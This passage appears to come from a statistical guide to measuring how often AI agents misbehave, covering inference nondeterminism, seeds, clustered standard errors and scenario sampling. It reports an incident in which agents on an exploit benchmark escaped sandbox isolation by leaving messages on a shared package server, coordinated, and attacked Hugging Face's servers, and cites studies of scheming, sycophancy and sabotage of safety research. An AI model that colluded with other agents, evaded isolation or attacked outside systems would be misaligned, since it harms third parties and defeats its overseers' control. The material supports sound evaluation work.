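Inference nondeterminism is variation in output that the computing system causes between runs with identical inputs and settings. It begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Every logit depends on many such sums.

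The rounding itself is repeatable, so something must change the order of addition from one run to the next. The common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputed this in September 2025. The company's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. But when they multiplied only the first row of the matrix, the result for that row differed from the one in the full multiplication.

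That second result suggests that the batch is the cause. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together, and the software divides its sums among the cores according to how many requests there are. When the server is busy, the batch is larger and the sums are divided differently, which changes the rounding. The server would return the same answers to exactly the same set of requests, but users cannot see or control what others send. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, give the same explanation in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

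The dispute matters in practice because a laboratory that runs its own server can control the batch but could do little about the timing of the cores.

Hardware and numerical precision also affect reproducibility. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 system configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, and repeated the runs in three number formats. The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps 7 binary digits of a number's fraction, FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23.

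The accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.2 percentage points in BF16, 5.7 in FP16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the BF16 figure corresponds to about three problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that does not write out long reasoning, varied by only 1.7 points in BF16. On another set of 500 problems, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

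Under greedy decoding, outputs diverge where two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each, and the rest of the output depended on that word. Long reasoning contains more near-ties and more text after each one.

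Providers can also change the model itself. Joshi and colleagues note that a provider may put a new version behind an unchanged name, and they also report OpenAI's warning that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, warn that commercial models change while their version identifiers stay the same. Rounding differences add noise, but an update can change the true rate, and averaging cannot remove that change.

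### How much outputs vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers switched the server to batch-invariant calculation routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

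If "New York City" had been a harmful action, the laboratory would have recorded the eight exceptions as a 0.8% rate of misbehavior at temperature 0, a setting that many people take to have no randomness. An engineer whose agent runs at temperature 0 could therefore truthfully report a deletion once in several hundred jobs.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They tested four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, running each combination of model, processor and batch size 50 times. In each run, they batched the test questions with other, randomly chosen questions. They then compared the token probabilities up to the first point where the texts differed. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed, and this pattern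 was much the same for every model and processor.

The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but softmax turns the same logit shift into a larger change for probabilities near 50% than for those near 0% or 100%. In a choice between two tokens, a small shift δ in the gap between their logits changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A shift of 0.2 moves a probability of 50% by 5 percentage points and a probability of 0.1% by 0.02 points.

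For a laboratory studying rare behavior, however, the relative change in the rate matters, and the effect near 0 is small only in absolute terms. For small p, a shift of δ multiplies the probability by about exp(δ), so the same shift of 0.2 turns one in 1,000 into one in 820. Even so, these shifts matter little for an estimated rate, because they go in both directions from run to run. If half the runs had a shift of +0.2 and half −0.2, the average rate would rise by only 2%, while an estimate based on 100 hits has a relative standard error of 10%.

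Yuan and colleagues' results at temperature 0.7 support this. They averaged 64 sampled runs per problem on the 30 competition problems, and the standard deviation of accuracy across six configurations was below 0.9 points for every model and number format. The reasoning model that varied by 9.2 points with greedy decoding in BF16 varied by 0.4 points here. Yuan and colleagues attribute the remaining variation largely to numerical precision, but each average comes from 1,920 runs, and sampling error alone could produce differences that large. That reasoning model even varied slightly more in FP32 than in BF16, which precision can't explain.

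Both studies used small models on at most four GPUs, while the largest commercial models run on many more. The evidence for those larger models comes from sending the same request repeatedly. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts, from asking for the capital of France to requesting a haiku about the ocean, ten times each to two Claude models through a commercial API at temperature 0. Outputs matched exactly in 58.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

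Fu and colleagues' results suggest that such a gap may arise because one model gives longer answers or more often has to choose between tokens of nearly equal probability. Monteuuis and colleagues did not test either explanation. Exact matching is also a stricter standard than a laboratory needs, since two differently worded answers can both be hits or both be clean. But these tasks were short, and an agent's run has many more points at which outputs can diverge.

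### Repeats at temperature 0 are not independent samples

Suppose the laboratory runs the engineer's folder 1,000 times at temperature 0, on a server with batch-invariant routines and with tools that always return the same results. All 1,000 runs are identical, and none deletes a file. The laboratory has only one independent observation, so it cannot use the rule of three to put the rate below 0.3%. The runs show that greedy decoding does not delete a file in this setup, but they provide little evidence about how often a product running at temperature 1.0 would.

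On an ordinary server the repeats differ a little, and it is harder to say how much evidence they add. The 80 texts about Feynman are not independent, since they share their first 102 tokens. If the agent had to depart from its usual text within those tokens to make a deletion, further repeats under the same conditions would be unlikely to show one. The split between 992 and 8 presumably also depended on the server's batch sizes, and could have been different at a quieter or busier hour. The intervals in the previous section assume independent runs with a constant probability, and neither condition holds here. The next section covers how to allow for runs that resemble each other, including the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends.

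When the product runs at temperature 0, the laboratory must test at temperature 0 too. It should then vary the server's conditions as they vary in practice, by mixing its runs with other traffic or repeating the series at several batch sizes. If it sends one request at a time to an idle machine, it may never reproduce a failure that occurs under heavy load, when two tokens are nearly tied and the server picks the wrong one.

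Joshi and colleagues argue that tests with deterministic decoding underestimate rare risks, because dangerous outputs appear only when the evaluator samples many times. This is true when the harmful branch is unlikely, but such a test can also overstate the risk. In the example of ten near-even choices, a behavior with a rate of one in 1,000 happens every time under deterministic decoding. A result at temperature 0 is therefore not a reliable lower bound on the rate at temperature 1.0.

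### A fixed seed does not guarantee a replay

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. If the laboratory reuses the seed of a run that deleted the files, it can expect to get the deletion again only when the token probabilities are also exactly the same.

One common sampling method draws a number between 0 and 1 and assigns each token an interval of that range as long as its probability. In the two-way choice, listing covers 0 to 0.999 and deletion covers the rest, so a draw of 0.9991 gives a deletion. If the replay runs in a different batch and the probability of deletion falls from 0.0010 to 0.0008, the deletion interval starts at 0.9992 and the same draw gives a harmless listing. This 20% fall in probability turns 20% of replayed deletions into listings.

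The replay must also reach that choice with the same preceding text. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding differences give the average token a 0.05% chance of changing under the same seed. A replay would then get through 1,000 tokens unchanged 61% of the time and through 10,000 tokens less than 1% of the time, so long agent runs would almost never repeat exactly. Yuan and colleagues add that a different order of computation can change the sequence of random numbers, and that deterministic settings in common machine-learning software do not always prevent differences. OpenAI offers a seed parameter but, according to Joshi and colleagues, promises only mostly consistent results.

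A laboratory that runs the model itself can eliminate this nondeterminism with batch-invariant software. In a Thinking Machines Lab test of a small model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on a standard server and 42 seconds on the improved deterministic one. Computing in FP32 makes rounding differences smaller and rarer but does not rule them out, and Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

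With deterministic software, the laboratory can sample at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0 and give every run its own seed. The runs are then independent draws, as a rate estimate requires, and the laboratory can still replay any of the three that deleted files. For a replay, it would also need to restore the folder and the tools to their starting state, since tools can return different results the second time. For a model behind a commercial API, the full transcript is a better record of a hit than the seed.

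### Spreading runs out and logging the settings

Load and hardware have only a small effect on the rate when the laboratory samples at the same temperature as the product, but every run in a short series shares that effect. Suppose conditions on a given day shift the rate by about 10% up or down. If the laboratory collects 100 hits in one day, the 10% sampling error combines with the 10% daily error for a total error of 14%. If it spreads the same runs over ten days, the daily shifts partly cancel, and the total error is 10.5%.

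If the laboratory compares two system prompts by running the old one on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, an overnight change in the service looks like an effect of the prompt. Alternating the prompts from run to run exposes both to the same conditions.

Spreading runs over a longer period increases the risk that the provider updates the model partway through. If an update raised the deletion rate from 0.2% to 0.6% after 500 of 1,000 runs, the laboratory would expect one hit before the update and three after, and would report 0.4%, which matches neither version's rate. The laboratory can't detect the change from counts that small, so it has to use its logs. OpenAI returns a value called system_fingerprint with its answers to help users track these changes. Where a provider offers nothing similar, running a fixed set of test prompts at the start and end of each day gives a rougher check.

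The software between the laboratory and the model can also change. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of its settings for reasoning effort on requests to Claude 4.6 or newer models. It has passed the setting on since then, so two identical requests sent before and after that date could have run at different levels of effort, and nothing in the requests would show it.

Ezell and colleagues' list of incident records already covers the timestamped transcript, the tool results, the model version, the temperature and the seed. For each run, the log should also contain:

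- the model name in the request, and any version or fingerprint in the reply;
- top-p, top-k and reasoning effort, including the ones left at their defaults;
- the name of any intermediary service;
- on the laboratory's own hardware, the type and number of GPUs, the number format, the batch size, and the version of the serving software.

Baltes and colleagues ask software engineering researchers for much of the same information. They cite a review of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and published their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. Baltes and colleagues also recommend including an open model as a baseline. A provider can change or withdraw a commercial model at any time, but a laboratory that keeps its own copy of an open model can rerun the engineer's folder on the same version years later.

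## Repeated runs and independent scenarios

The laboratory now wants the deletion rate for tidying jobs in general, not only for the engineer's folder. Suppose it builds five scenarios, runs each one 400 times, and counts 20 deletions in 2,000 runs, or 1.0%. The Wilson interval for 20 hits in 2,000 independent runs is 0.65% to 1.54%. That interval would be right if the laboratory had built a new folder for every run, but it built only five, and a 401st run on one of them adds almost no information about folders that the laboratory has never tried.

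### Two sources of error

Each scenario j has its own elicitation probability, pⱼ. If the five scenarios are drawn at random from a large population of possible tidying jobs, the general rate is μ, the average of pⱼ over that population. The observed rate on one scenario differs from μ because pⱼ differs from μ and because the share of hits in K runs differs from pⱼ by chance.

Let σ_b² be the variance of pⱼ between scenarios, and σ_w² the average variance of a single run within a scenario, which is the population average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the observed rate on one scenario has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/K. Averaging over J independent scenarios divides this by J:

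variance of the estimated rate = σ_b²/J + σ_w²/(JK).

The number of runs per scenario, K, appears only in the second term. The previous section used this decomposition for temperature, with Miller's test questions in place of scenarios.

Suppose the general rate is 1% and the standard deviation between scenarios, σ_b, is 2.2 percentage points. Most scenarios then have rates well below 1%, and a few have rates of several percent. The table shows the standard error with five scenarios.

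| Runs per scenario | Total runs | Standard error if all runs were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1.41 points | 1.69 points |
| 100 | 500 | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| 4,000 | 20,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Going from 400 to 4,000 runs per scenario requires 18,000 extra runs and reduces the standard error by 0.02 points. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be σ_b/√5, or just under 1 point.

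If the laboratory makes a claim only about the average rate on these five scenarios, the first term disappears, because the five are the whole population, and the standard error is about 0.2 points. The 2,000 runs therefore give a precise estimate for these five folders, but a very imprecise one for tidying jobs in general.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

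ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

For yes-or-no outcomes, the denominator equals μ(1 − μ), so ρ is 0.05 in the example. ρ is also the correlation between two runs on the same scenario. If one run is a hit, the chance that another run on that scenario is also a hit is μ + ρ(1 − μ), which is about 6% here, six times the overall rate.

Substituting ρ into the variance formula gives

variance = [μ(1 − μ)/(JK)] × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

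The first bracket is the variance for JK independent runs. The second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For five scenarios with 400 runs each, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.05, or 20.95, so the 2,000 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent runs. The effective sample size cannot exceed J/ρ, which is 100 here.

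Putting the effective numbers, 95.5 runs and 0.955 hits, into the Wilson formula gives a rough interval of 0.2% to 5.6% for the general rate, compared with 0.65% to 1.54% for independent runs.

For the identical repeats at temperature 0, ρ is 1 and the design effect is K.

An intraclass correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but it means something different for a rare behavior than for a common one. If c is the standard deviation between scenarios divided by the average rate, then for small μ

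ρ ≈ c²μ, and the design effect ≈ 1 + c² × (expected hits per scenario).

At a rate of 1%, ρ = 0.05 requires c to be about 2.2. At 0.1%, it would require c to be about 7, meaning nearly all the hits come from a few scenarios. A laboratory therefore shouldn't apply a value of ρ measured on common failures to rare ones. By the second formula, if c is about 1, the design effect reaches 2 once the laboratory expects one hit per scenario, and the gain from more runs on the same scenarios then shrinks quickly.

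Little is known about ρ for rare misbehavior. Wang and colleagues attributed 75% of variance to differences between rebuilt incidents, but they used rates averaged over a few runs. For single runs, ρ would be lower, though probably still far above 0.05. Harm was also common in that set, so the estimate may not apply to rare misbehavior.

Run length may also affect ρ. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sampled most questions at least 30 times and split each model's error into a consistent part and a part that varied between samples. The varying part's share of the error grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. If misbehavior follows the same pattern, long agent runs would have a lower ρ than short ones, but the study measured mostly ordinary mistakes on benchmarks with known answers.

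### Clustered standard errors

The laboratory does not need to know ρ in advance, because it can estimate the uncertainty from the data. A clustered standard error groups the runs by scenario and measures how far the groups, not the single runs, stray from the average. The four scenarios in the first section had 1,000 runs each and 0, 2, 10 and 28 hits. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the overall rate, which is 40 in 4,000, or 1.0%.
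2. Subtract it from each run's result, which gives 0.99 for a hit and −0.01 for a clean run.
3. Add these numbers up within each scenario. The totals are −10, −8, 0 and 18, the differences between each scenario's hits and the 10 that the overall rate predicts.
4. Square the totals and add them, which gives 488.
5. Take the square root and divide by the number of runs. The result is 22.1/4,000, or 0.55 percentage points.

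The ordinary standard error is 0.16 points, calculated from the sum of the runs' squared numbers, which is 39.6. The clustered version is 3.5 times as large because it also includes the product of the numbers for every pair of runs from the same scenario. These products would cancel on average if the scenarios had the same rate, but they don't here because runs on the long-session scenario misbehave together far more often than they would by chance.

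Miller derives this formula for test questions that come in related groups and measures its effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The last column below is a rough calculation from the other figures, assuming all groups in a benchmark are the same size.

| Benchmark | What the questions in a group share | Average group size | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied ρ |
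|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | One question in ten languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

Accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, which had only 16 questions per passage. A laboratory that makes hundreds of runs per scenario can see a similar increase with a far smaller within-scenario correlation ρ, because the design effect depends on the product of ρ and the number of runs per scenario.

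Miller also warns against computing one pooled standard error over several answers to the same question, because those answers aren't independent draws. He recommends averaging each question's answers first, then computing the standard error from those averages. With equal numbers of runs per scenario, this gives the same standard error as clustering by scenario, apart from a small-sample correction.

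### Few scenarios or few hits

Clustered standard errors rely on large-sample theory, where the sample size is the number of scenarios, and four is far too few. The formula underestimates the variance because it measures each scenario's distance from the average of the four, which lies closer to them than the true general rate does. Multiplying the variance by J/(J − 1) corrects for this on average and raises the standard error from 0.55 to 0.64 points. Four scenarios also give an imprecise estimate of the spread between scenarios, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The t distribution with J − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom gives 3.18, which makes the 95% interval −1.0% to 3.0%.

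These corrections can't help if the sample contains none of the scenarios in which the behavior occurs. Suppose one tidying job in 20 has some feature that makes the agent delete protected files 20% of the time, and the other 19 never do. The general rate is 1%. A random set of five scenarios contains no dangerous one 77% of the time. In that case, the laboratory sees no deletions in 2,000 runs, and the clustered standard error is zero. The rule of three, wrongly applied to the runs, gives an upper limit of 0.15%, less than a sixth of the true rate.

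Too few hits can also make the clustered standard error misleadingly small. If the laboratory gets three hits in 2,000 runs, and they fall in three different scenarios out of five, the clustered standard error is 0.055 percentage points, compared with 0.087 for the ordinary one. Three hits would land in three different scenarios 48% of the time even if all five had the same rate, so their arrangement provides almost no information about ρ, and the smaller standard error does not show that the estimate is more precise. If all three hits fall in one scenario, the clustered standard error is 0.134 percentage points. The laboratory should use the larger of the two standard errors, or assume a plausible ρ and use the design effect.

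### Beta-binomial models, mixed models and the bootstrap

A beta-binomial model assumes that the scenarios' elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that each scenario's hits are binomial given its probability. The model has two unknowns, μ and ρ, and software finds the pair that makes the observed counts most probable. For 0, 2, 10 and 28 hits, the best fit has μ near 1.0% and ρ near 0.02. The 95% interval for μ, which contains the values that fit the data nearly as well, runs from about 0.2% to 10%.

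The upper limit is so high because beta distributions that fit these counts have a long tail. They allow for a few scenarios with very high rates, which a sample of four would easily miss. Allowing for such scenarios is sensible here, but the allowance depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, which four counts can't test.

A mixed logistic model is more general. It gives each scenario a random shift in its log-odds of a hit, usually drawn from a normal distribution, and can include the system prompt or the model version as further factors. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, explains the linear version for experiments that show many stimuli to many people. Researchers add the stimuli as a second random variable when they want conclusions about all stimuli of that kind. A mixed model accounts only for the groupings that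 the analyst specifies, so if three of the laboratory's scenarios are copies of one folder with different file names and the analyst doesn't group them, the model will treat them as independent.

The bootstrap does not assume a particular shape for the distribution. Here it resamples whole scenarios with replacement, keeping all the runs of each one drawn. Four scenarios give only 256 equally likely resamples, and the middle 95% of their estimated rates runs from 0.10% to 2.15%. About a third of the resamples leave out the long-session scenario, which supplied 28 of the 40 hits. The standard deviation of the 256 estimates is exactly Miller's uncorrected standard error of 0.55 percentage points, so this interval has the same weakness when there are few scenarios.

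The evalci library by Chandrahas implements this bootstrap in its cluster_ci function, which addresses the same problem as Miller's formula. Chandrahas attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on different questions about a shared passage. None of the validation checks that Chandrahas lists tests a small number of clusters, so the interval may be unreliable with only four or five scenarios.

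| Method | 95% interval for the general rate, from the same 40 hits |
|---|---|
| Wilson, treating 4,000 runs as independent | 0.74% to 1.36% |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | −0.1% to 2.1% |
| Corrected clustered standard error × 3.18 | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| Bootstrap over scenarios | 0.10% to 2.15% |
| Beta-binomial | about 0.2% to 10% |

The last four intervals disagree because four scenarios are too little data, and a better formula wouldn't fix that. The next section covers how many scenarios a laboratory should build.

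### Clark's argument and the replies to it

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than 50 years. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized language experiments for what he called "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A typical experiment might compare how quickly people read two kinds of words, using 20 of each. The researchers treated the participants as a random sample of people but the words as fixed, as if no other words existed. Their papers made claims about language in general, but their tests could support claims only about those 40 words.

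Clark's remedy combined two test statistics. F₁ treats only participants as a random sample, and F₂ treats only words that way. The combined statistic,

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂),

is always smaller than either, so it is harder to reach significance with it. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, checked these tests by simulation. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended, so a test with a nominal 5% error rate would be wrong at least half the time. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when the words differ little from one another, and then it misses real effects.

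Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from Clark. Many had begun to require that both F₁ and F₂ be significant, a rule with no statistical foundation. Many experiments match the words across conditions or use the same words in each. This removes most of the bias Clark described, so the ordinary F₁ test is adequate for them.

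That reply applies to a laboratory comparing two system prompts. If it tests both prompts on the same scenarios, differences between scenarios largely cancel. Suppose the new prompt halves the hits on the four scenarios, from 0, 2, 10 and 28 to 0, 1, 5 and 14. Miller's paired version of the clustered formula uses the difference between the prompts on each scenario, and gives a standard error of 0.28 points for the drop of 0.5 points. Treating the two sets of scenarios as unrelated would give 0.62. Some uncertainty remains with pairing because a new prompt can help more on some scenarios than on others. Here the drop is only 1.8 standard errors, which is well short of significance with four scenarios.

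The same habit persists outside language research. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalyzed brain-imaging experiments, treating the stimuli as a random sample, and found much smaller standardized effects. The paper points out that few researchers would trust a comparison between two groups of five highly variable people, yet many routinely compare stimuli this way.

Tal Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extends Clark's argument beyond words to every factor researchers mean to generalize over, including tasks and research sites. Yarkoni argues that leaving these factors out of the statistical model can greatly inflate false-positive rates, and that it leads researchers to make sweeping verbal claims that have little connection to the quantities they estimated. In the deletion study, these factors would include the wording of the engineer's instruction, the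 set of tools and the agent software. A laboratory that varies only the folder has no evidence that its results generalize across the other factors.

Daniël Lakens and two co-authors replied that nobody can define the full set of possible tasks and measures a study would have to sample from. Their objection partly applies here too. The laboratory built its scenarios by hand, and there is no list of all tidying jobs to draw from at random, so any interval for "tidying jobs in general" describes a hypothetical population that resembles the laboratory's set. But the problem with the Wilson interval remains however that population is defined, because 2,000 runs on five folders sample it only five times.

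### Runs that influence one another

Everything so far assumes that runs are independent once the scenario is fixed. That assumption failed in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the records at OpenAI.

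OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specific vulnerability in a program. Each agent ran in its own sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the others. But all of them installed software through the same package server, and agents discovered they could leave messages there in directory names. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files this way. On July 11, one of them found a way to read files on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents then took part in the attack.

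By these counts, about 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began. The attackers made up at most about 3.5% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. None of these figures estimates the probability that an agent working alone would attack Hugging Face.

The agents' decisions depended on one another. Participation climbed from about 20% to over 90% of the active agents after one of them confirmed that the file-reading method worked. Agents also gave each other assignments. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, 9 agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gain information for the rest. On July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not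 determine, so the lengths of the runs were also linked.

A design effect can't correct for communication between runs. It widens the interval around a rate but assumes that each run's probability doesn't depend on how many other runs there are, which is false when they communicate. In an invented example, an agent on its own has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a working exploit, and 90% of agents join in once anyone has posted one. The table shows the average share of agents that attack.

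| Agents sharing a board | Chance that at least one finds an exploit | Average share that attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 57% |

A batch of 1,000 runs would usually show either no attacks or about 900. A laboratory that saw 900 attacks and treated the runs as independent would report a rate of 90% with a Wilson interval of 88% to 92%, although the rate for a lone agent is 0.1%.

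For a claim about such groups, the whole batch is one observation. With one attack in one batch, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of an attack in another batch under the same conditions is 2.5% to 100%. The incident therefore shows that such an attack can happen but provides very little information about how often it would. The agents within the batch also differed, since about 95% of those involved were instances of an unreleased research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts that METR read by searching for the board's address. This suited METR's aim of explaining the attack, but the set leaves out agents that never found the board.

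A laboratory can reduce the risk of runs influencing one another by giving each run fresh files, accounts and caches, and by checking for any service that all runs can write to. The package server at OpenAI looked harmless because agents needed it only to install software. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, the shared channel was the public internet. A simple test is to do some runs alone and others in large simultaneous batches, then compare hit rates. Plotting hits against start time can also reveal behavior that spreads between runs.

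Running agents in isolation is the right design only if they are isolated in use. If the engineer's company lets its tidying agents share a notes file, an isolated run tests a situation that its customers never encounter. The laboratory then has to reproduce the whole group of agents, count each group as one run, and do many such runs.

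## How many scenario variants a general claim needs

Based on the four folders in the previous section, the deletion rate for tidying jobs in general could be anywhere between about 0.2% and 10%. More folders would narrow that range, but only if each one is a new draw from the population of tidying jobs. If the laboratory copies an old folder and renames its files, the copy adds little more information than extra runs on the old folder would.

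### What makes variants independent

Two variants are independent if, once the population average is known, knowing the rate on one does not help predict the rate on the other. How the laboratory makes its variants determines how close they come to independence and which population they represent.

| How the laboratory makes variants | What the variants share | What the set samples |
|---|---|---|
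| Rewords the engineer's instruction | Folder, files, tools and task | Ways of phrasing her request |
| Changes file names, dates and numbers | The structure of the folder and the conflict in it | Jobs built like hers |
| Moves the task to new domains, such as photo archives or accounts | One author's idea of what leads to a deletion | Tidying jobs that this author can imagine |
| Has several people or models write scenarios from one brief | The brief | Tidying jobs as the brief describes them |
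| Draws jobs at random from the product's logs | The product and its users | Tidying jobs in use |

Suppose the laboratory writes ten versions of the instruction for each of four folders, and the rates for two versions that share a folder have a correlation of 0.8. The design effect from the previous section then applies to variants as well as to runs, so the 40 variants provide as much information as 40/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 4.9, independent ones.

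The correlation between near-copies can be lower than that, because superficial changes can shift a rate substantially. Gringras (2026) removed the answer options from otherwise identical test questions in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Measured safety rose by 4.8 percentage points on a bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A judge model scored the open answers and a program extracted the multiple-choice ones, so some of the increase may come from the difference in scoring.

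Variants from a single generator can all share the same bias. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. Another model, the evaluator, played the user and produced the tool results, with instructions to look for misalignment. It sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them objectionable. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching the model to solve pupils' homework without giving them any teaching advice, and the tested models sometimes refused. A hundred variants from such a generator would share this bias, and an interval calculated from them would not reveal it.

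A laboratory that draws scenarios from several sources can detect bias in a source by comparing misbehavior rates across them. For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) drew 904 scenarios from two automated generators and from hand-written cases based on real incidents and adversarial testing. People reviewed every machine-written scenario before it entered the set.

### Variants kept because they worked

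Laboratories often write many candidate scenarios and keep the ones in which the model misbehaved. This is a good way to collect examples, but the remaining set can't be used to estimate how often the model misbehaves.

In an earlier example, one tidying job in 20 had a feature that made the agent delete protected files 20% of the time, and the others never led to a deletion, for a general rate of 1%. If the laboratory drafts 1,000 folders from that population, about 50 will have the feature. It runs each folder four times and keeps those with at least one deletion, which leaves about 30. In new runs, these 30 folders give a rate of 20%, or 20 times the general rate. Their rate in the runs used for selection is even higher, about 34%, because every kept folder had at least one deletion in those four runs. The full set of 4,000 runs has about 40 deletions, which gives the correct general rate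 of 1%, so the laboratory should record every candidate it tried, including the discarded ones.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of filter to build 400 scenarios that test for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the agent's task. Three models wrote candidate scenarios, each giving the agent a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. The researchers then ran four models on the candidates and kept only those in which a judge model found scheming in at least one run.

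A filtered set can still show how a rate changes when researchers vary one condition on the same scenarios. With no goal, hint or outside pressure, the five tested models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. A goal alone raised the rate to 74% to 81% for four of them. But the filter was applied with a goal and a hint present, so it discarded scenarios in which even these had no effect. The increase would probably be smaller in unfiltered scenarios.

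The lower figures also depend on the grader. On human-labeled runs, the judge had 100% recall, but its accuracy and precision (the share of its flags that were correct) were both 83.03%. Given perfect recall, those two figures can match only if the judge flagged every run that people had labeled clean. The test therefore does not show that false positives are rare, and they could account for part of the 22% to 32%.

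### If every variant shows the behavior, or none does

Some general claims concern the share of scenarios in which the behavior occurs at all. Suppose the laboratory draws J independent variants and counts a variant as showing the behavior if at least one of its runs is a hit. If the share of such scenarios in the population is s, all J variants show the behavior with probability s^J. The 95% lower limit is the share at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

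s^J = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/J).

If no variant shows the behavior, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/J). For large J this is about 3/J, which is the rule of three with variants in place of runs.

| Independent variants | If all show the behavior, the share is at least | If none does, the share is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
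| 299 | 99% | 1% |

A behavior that appears in all five scenarios tested could still be absent from nearly half of all scenarios. Mixed results are even less informative. Three of the laboratory's four folders produced a deletion, which gives a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval of 19% to 99% for the share.

These limits assume that the laboratory classifies every variant correctly. A verified hit settles the matter for its variant, but a zero may only mean too few runs. To allow for this, let r be the lowest rate that the laboratory cares about and d the probability that K runs catch a variant with that rate, which is 1 − (1 − r)^K. If a share q of scenarios has at least that rate, one variant produces a hit with probability of at least q × d. When all J variants are clean, the upper limit on q is

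q = (1 − 0.05^(1/J)) / d.

The table applies this to 59 clean variants and a rate of one in 500.

| Runs on each variant | Chance of catching a one-in-500 variant | Upper limit on the share of such scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | No limit |
| 100 | 18% | 27% |
| 500 | 63% | 7.8% |
| 1,497 | 95% | 5.2% |

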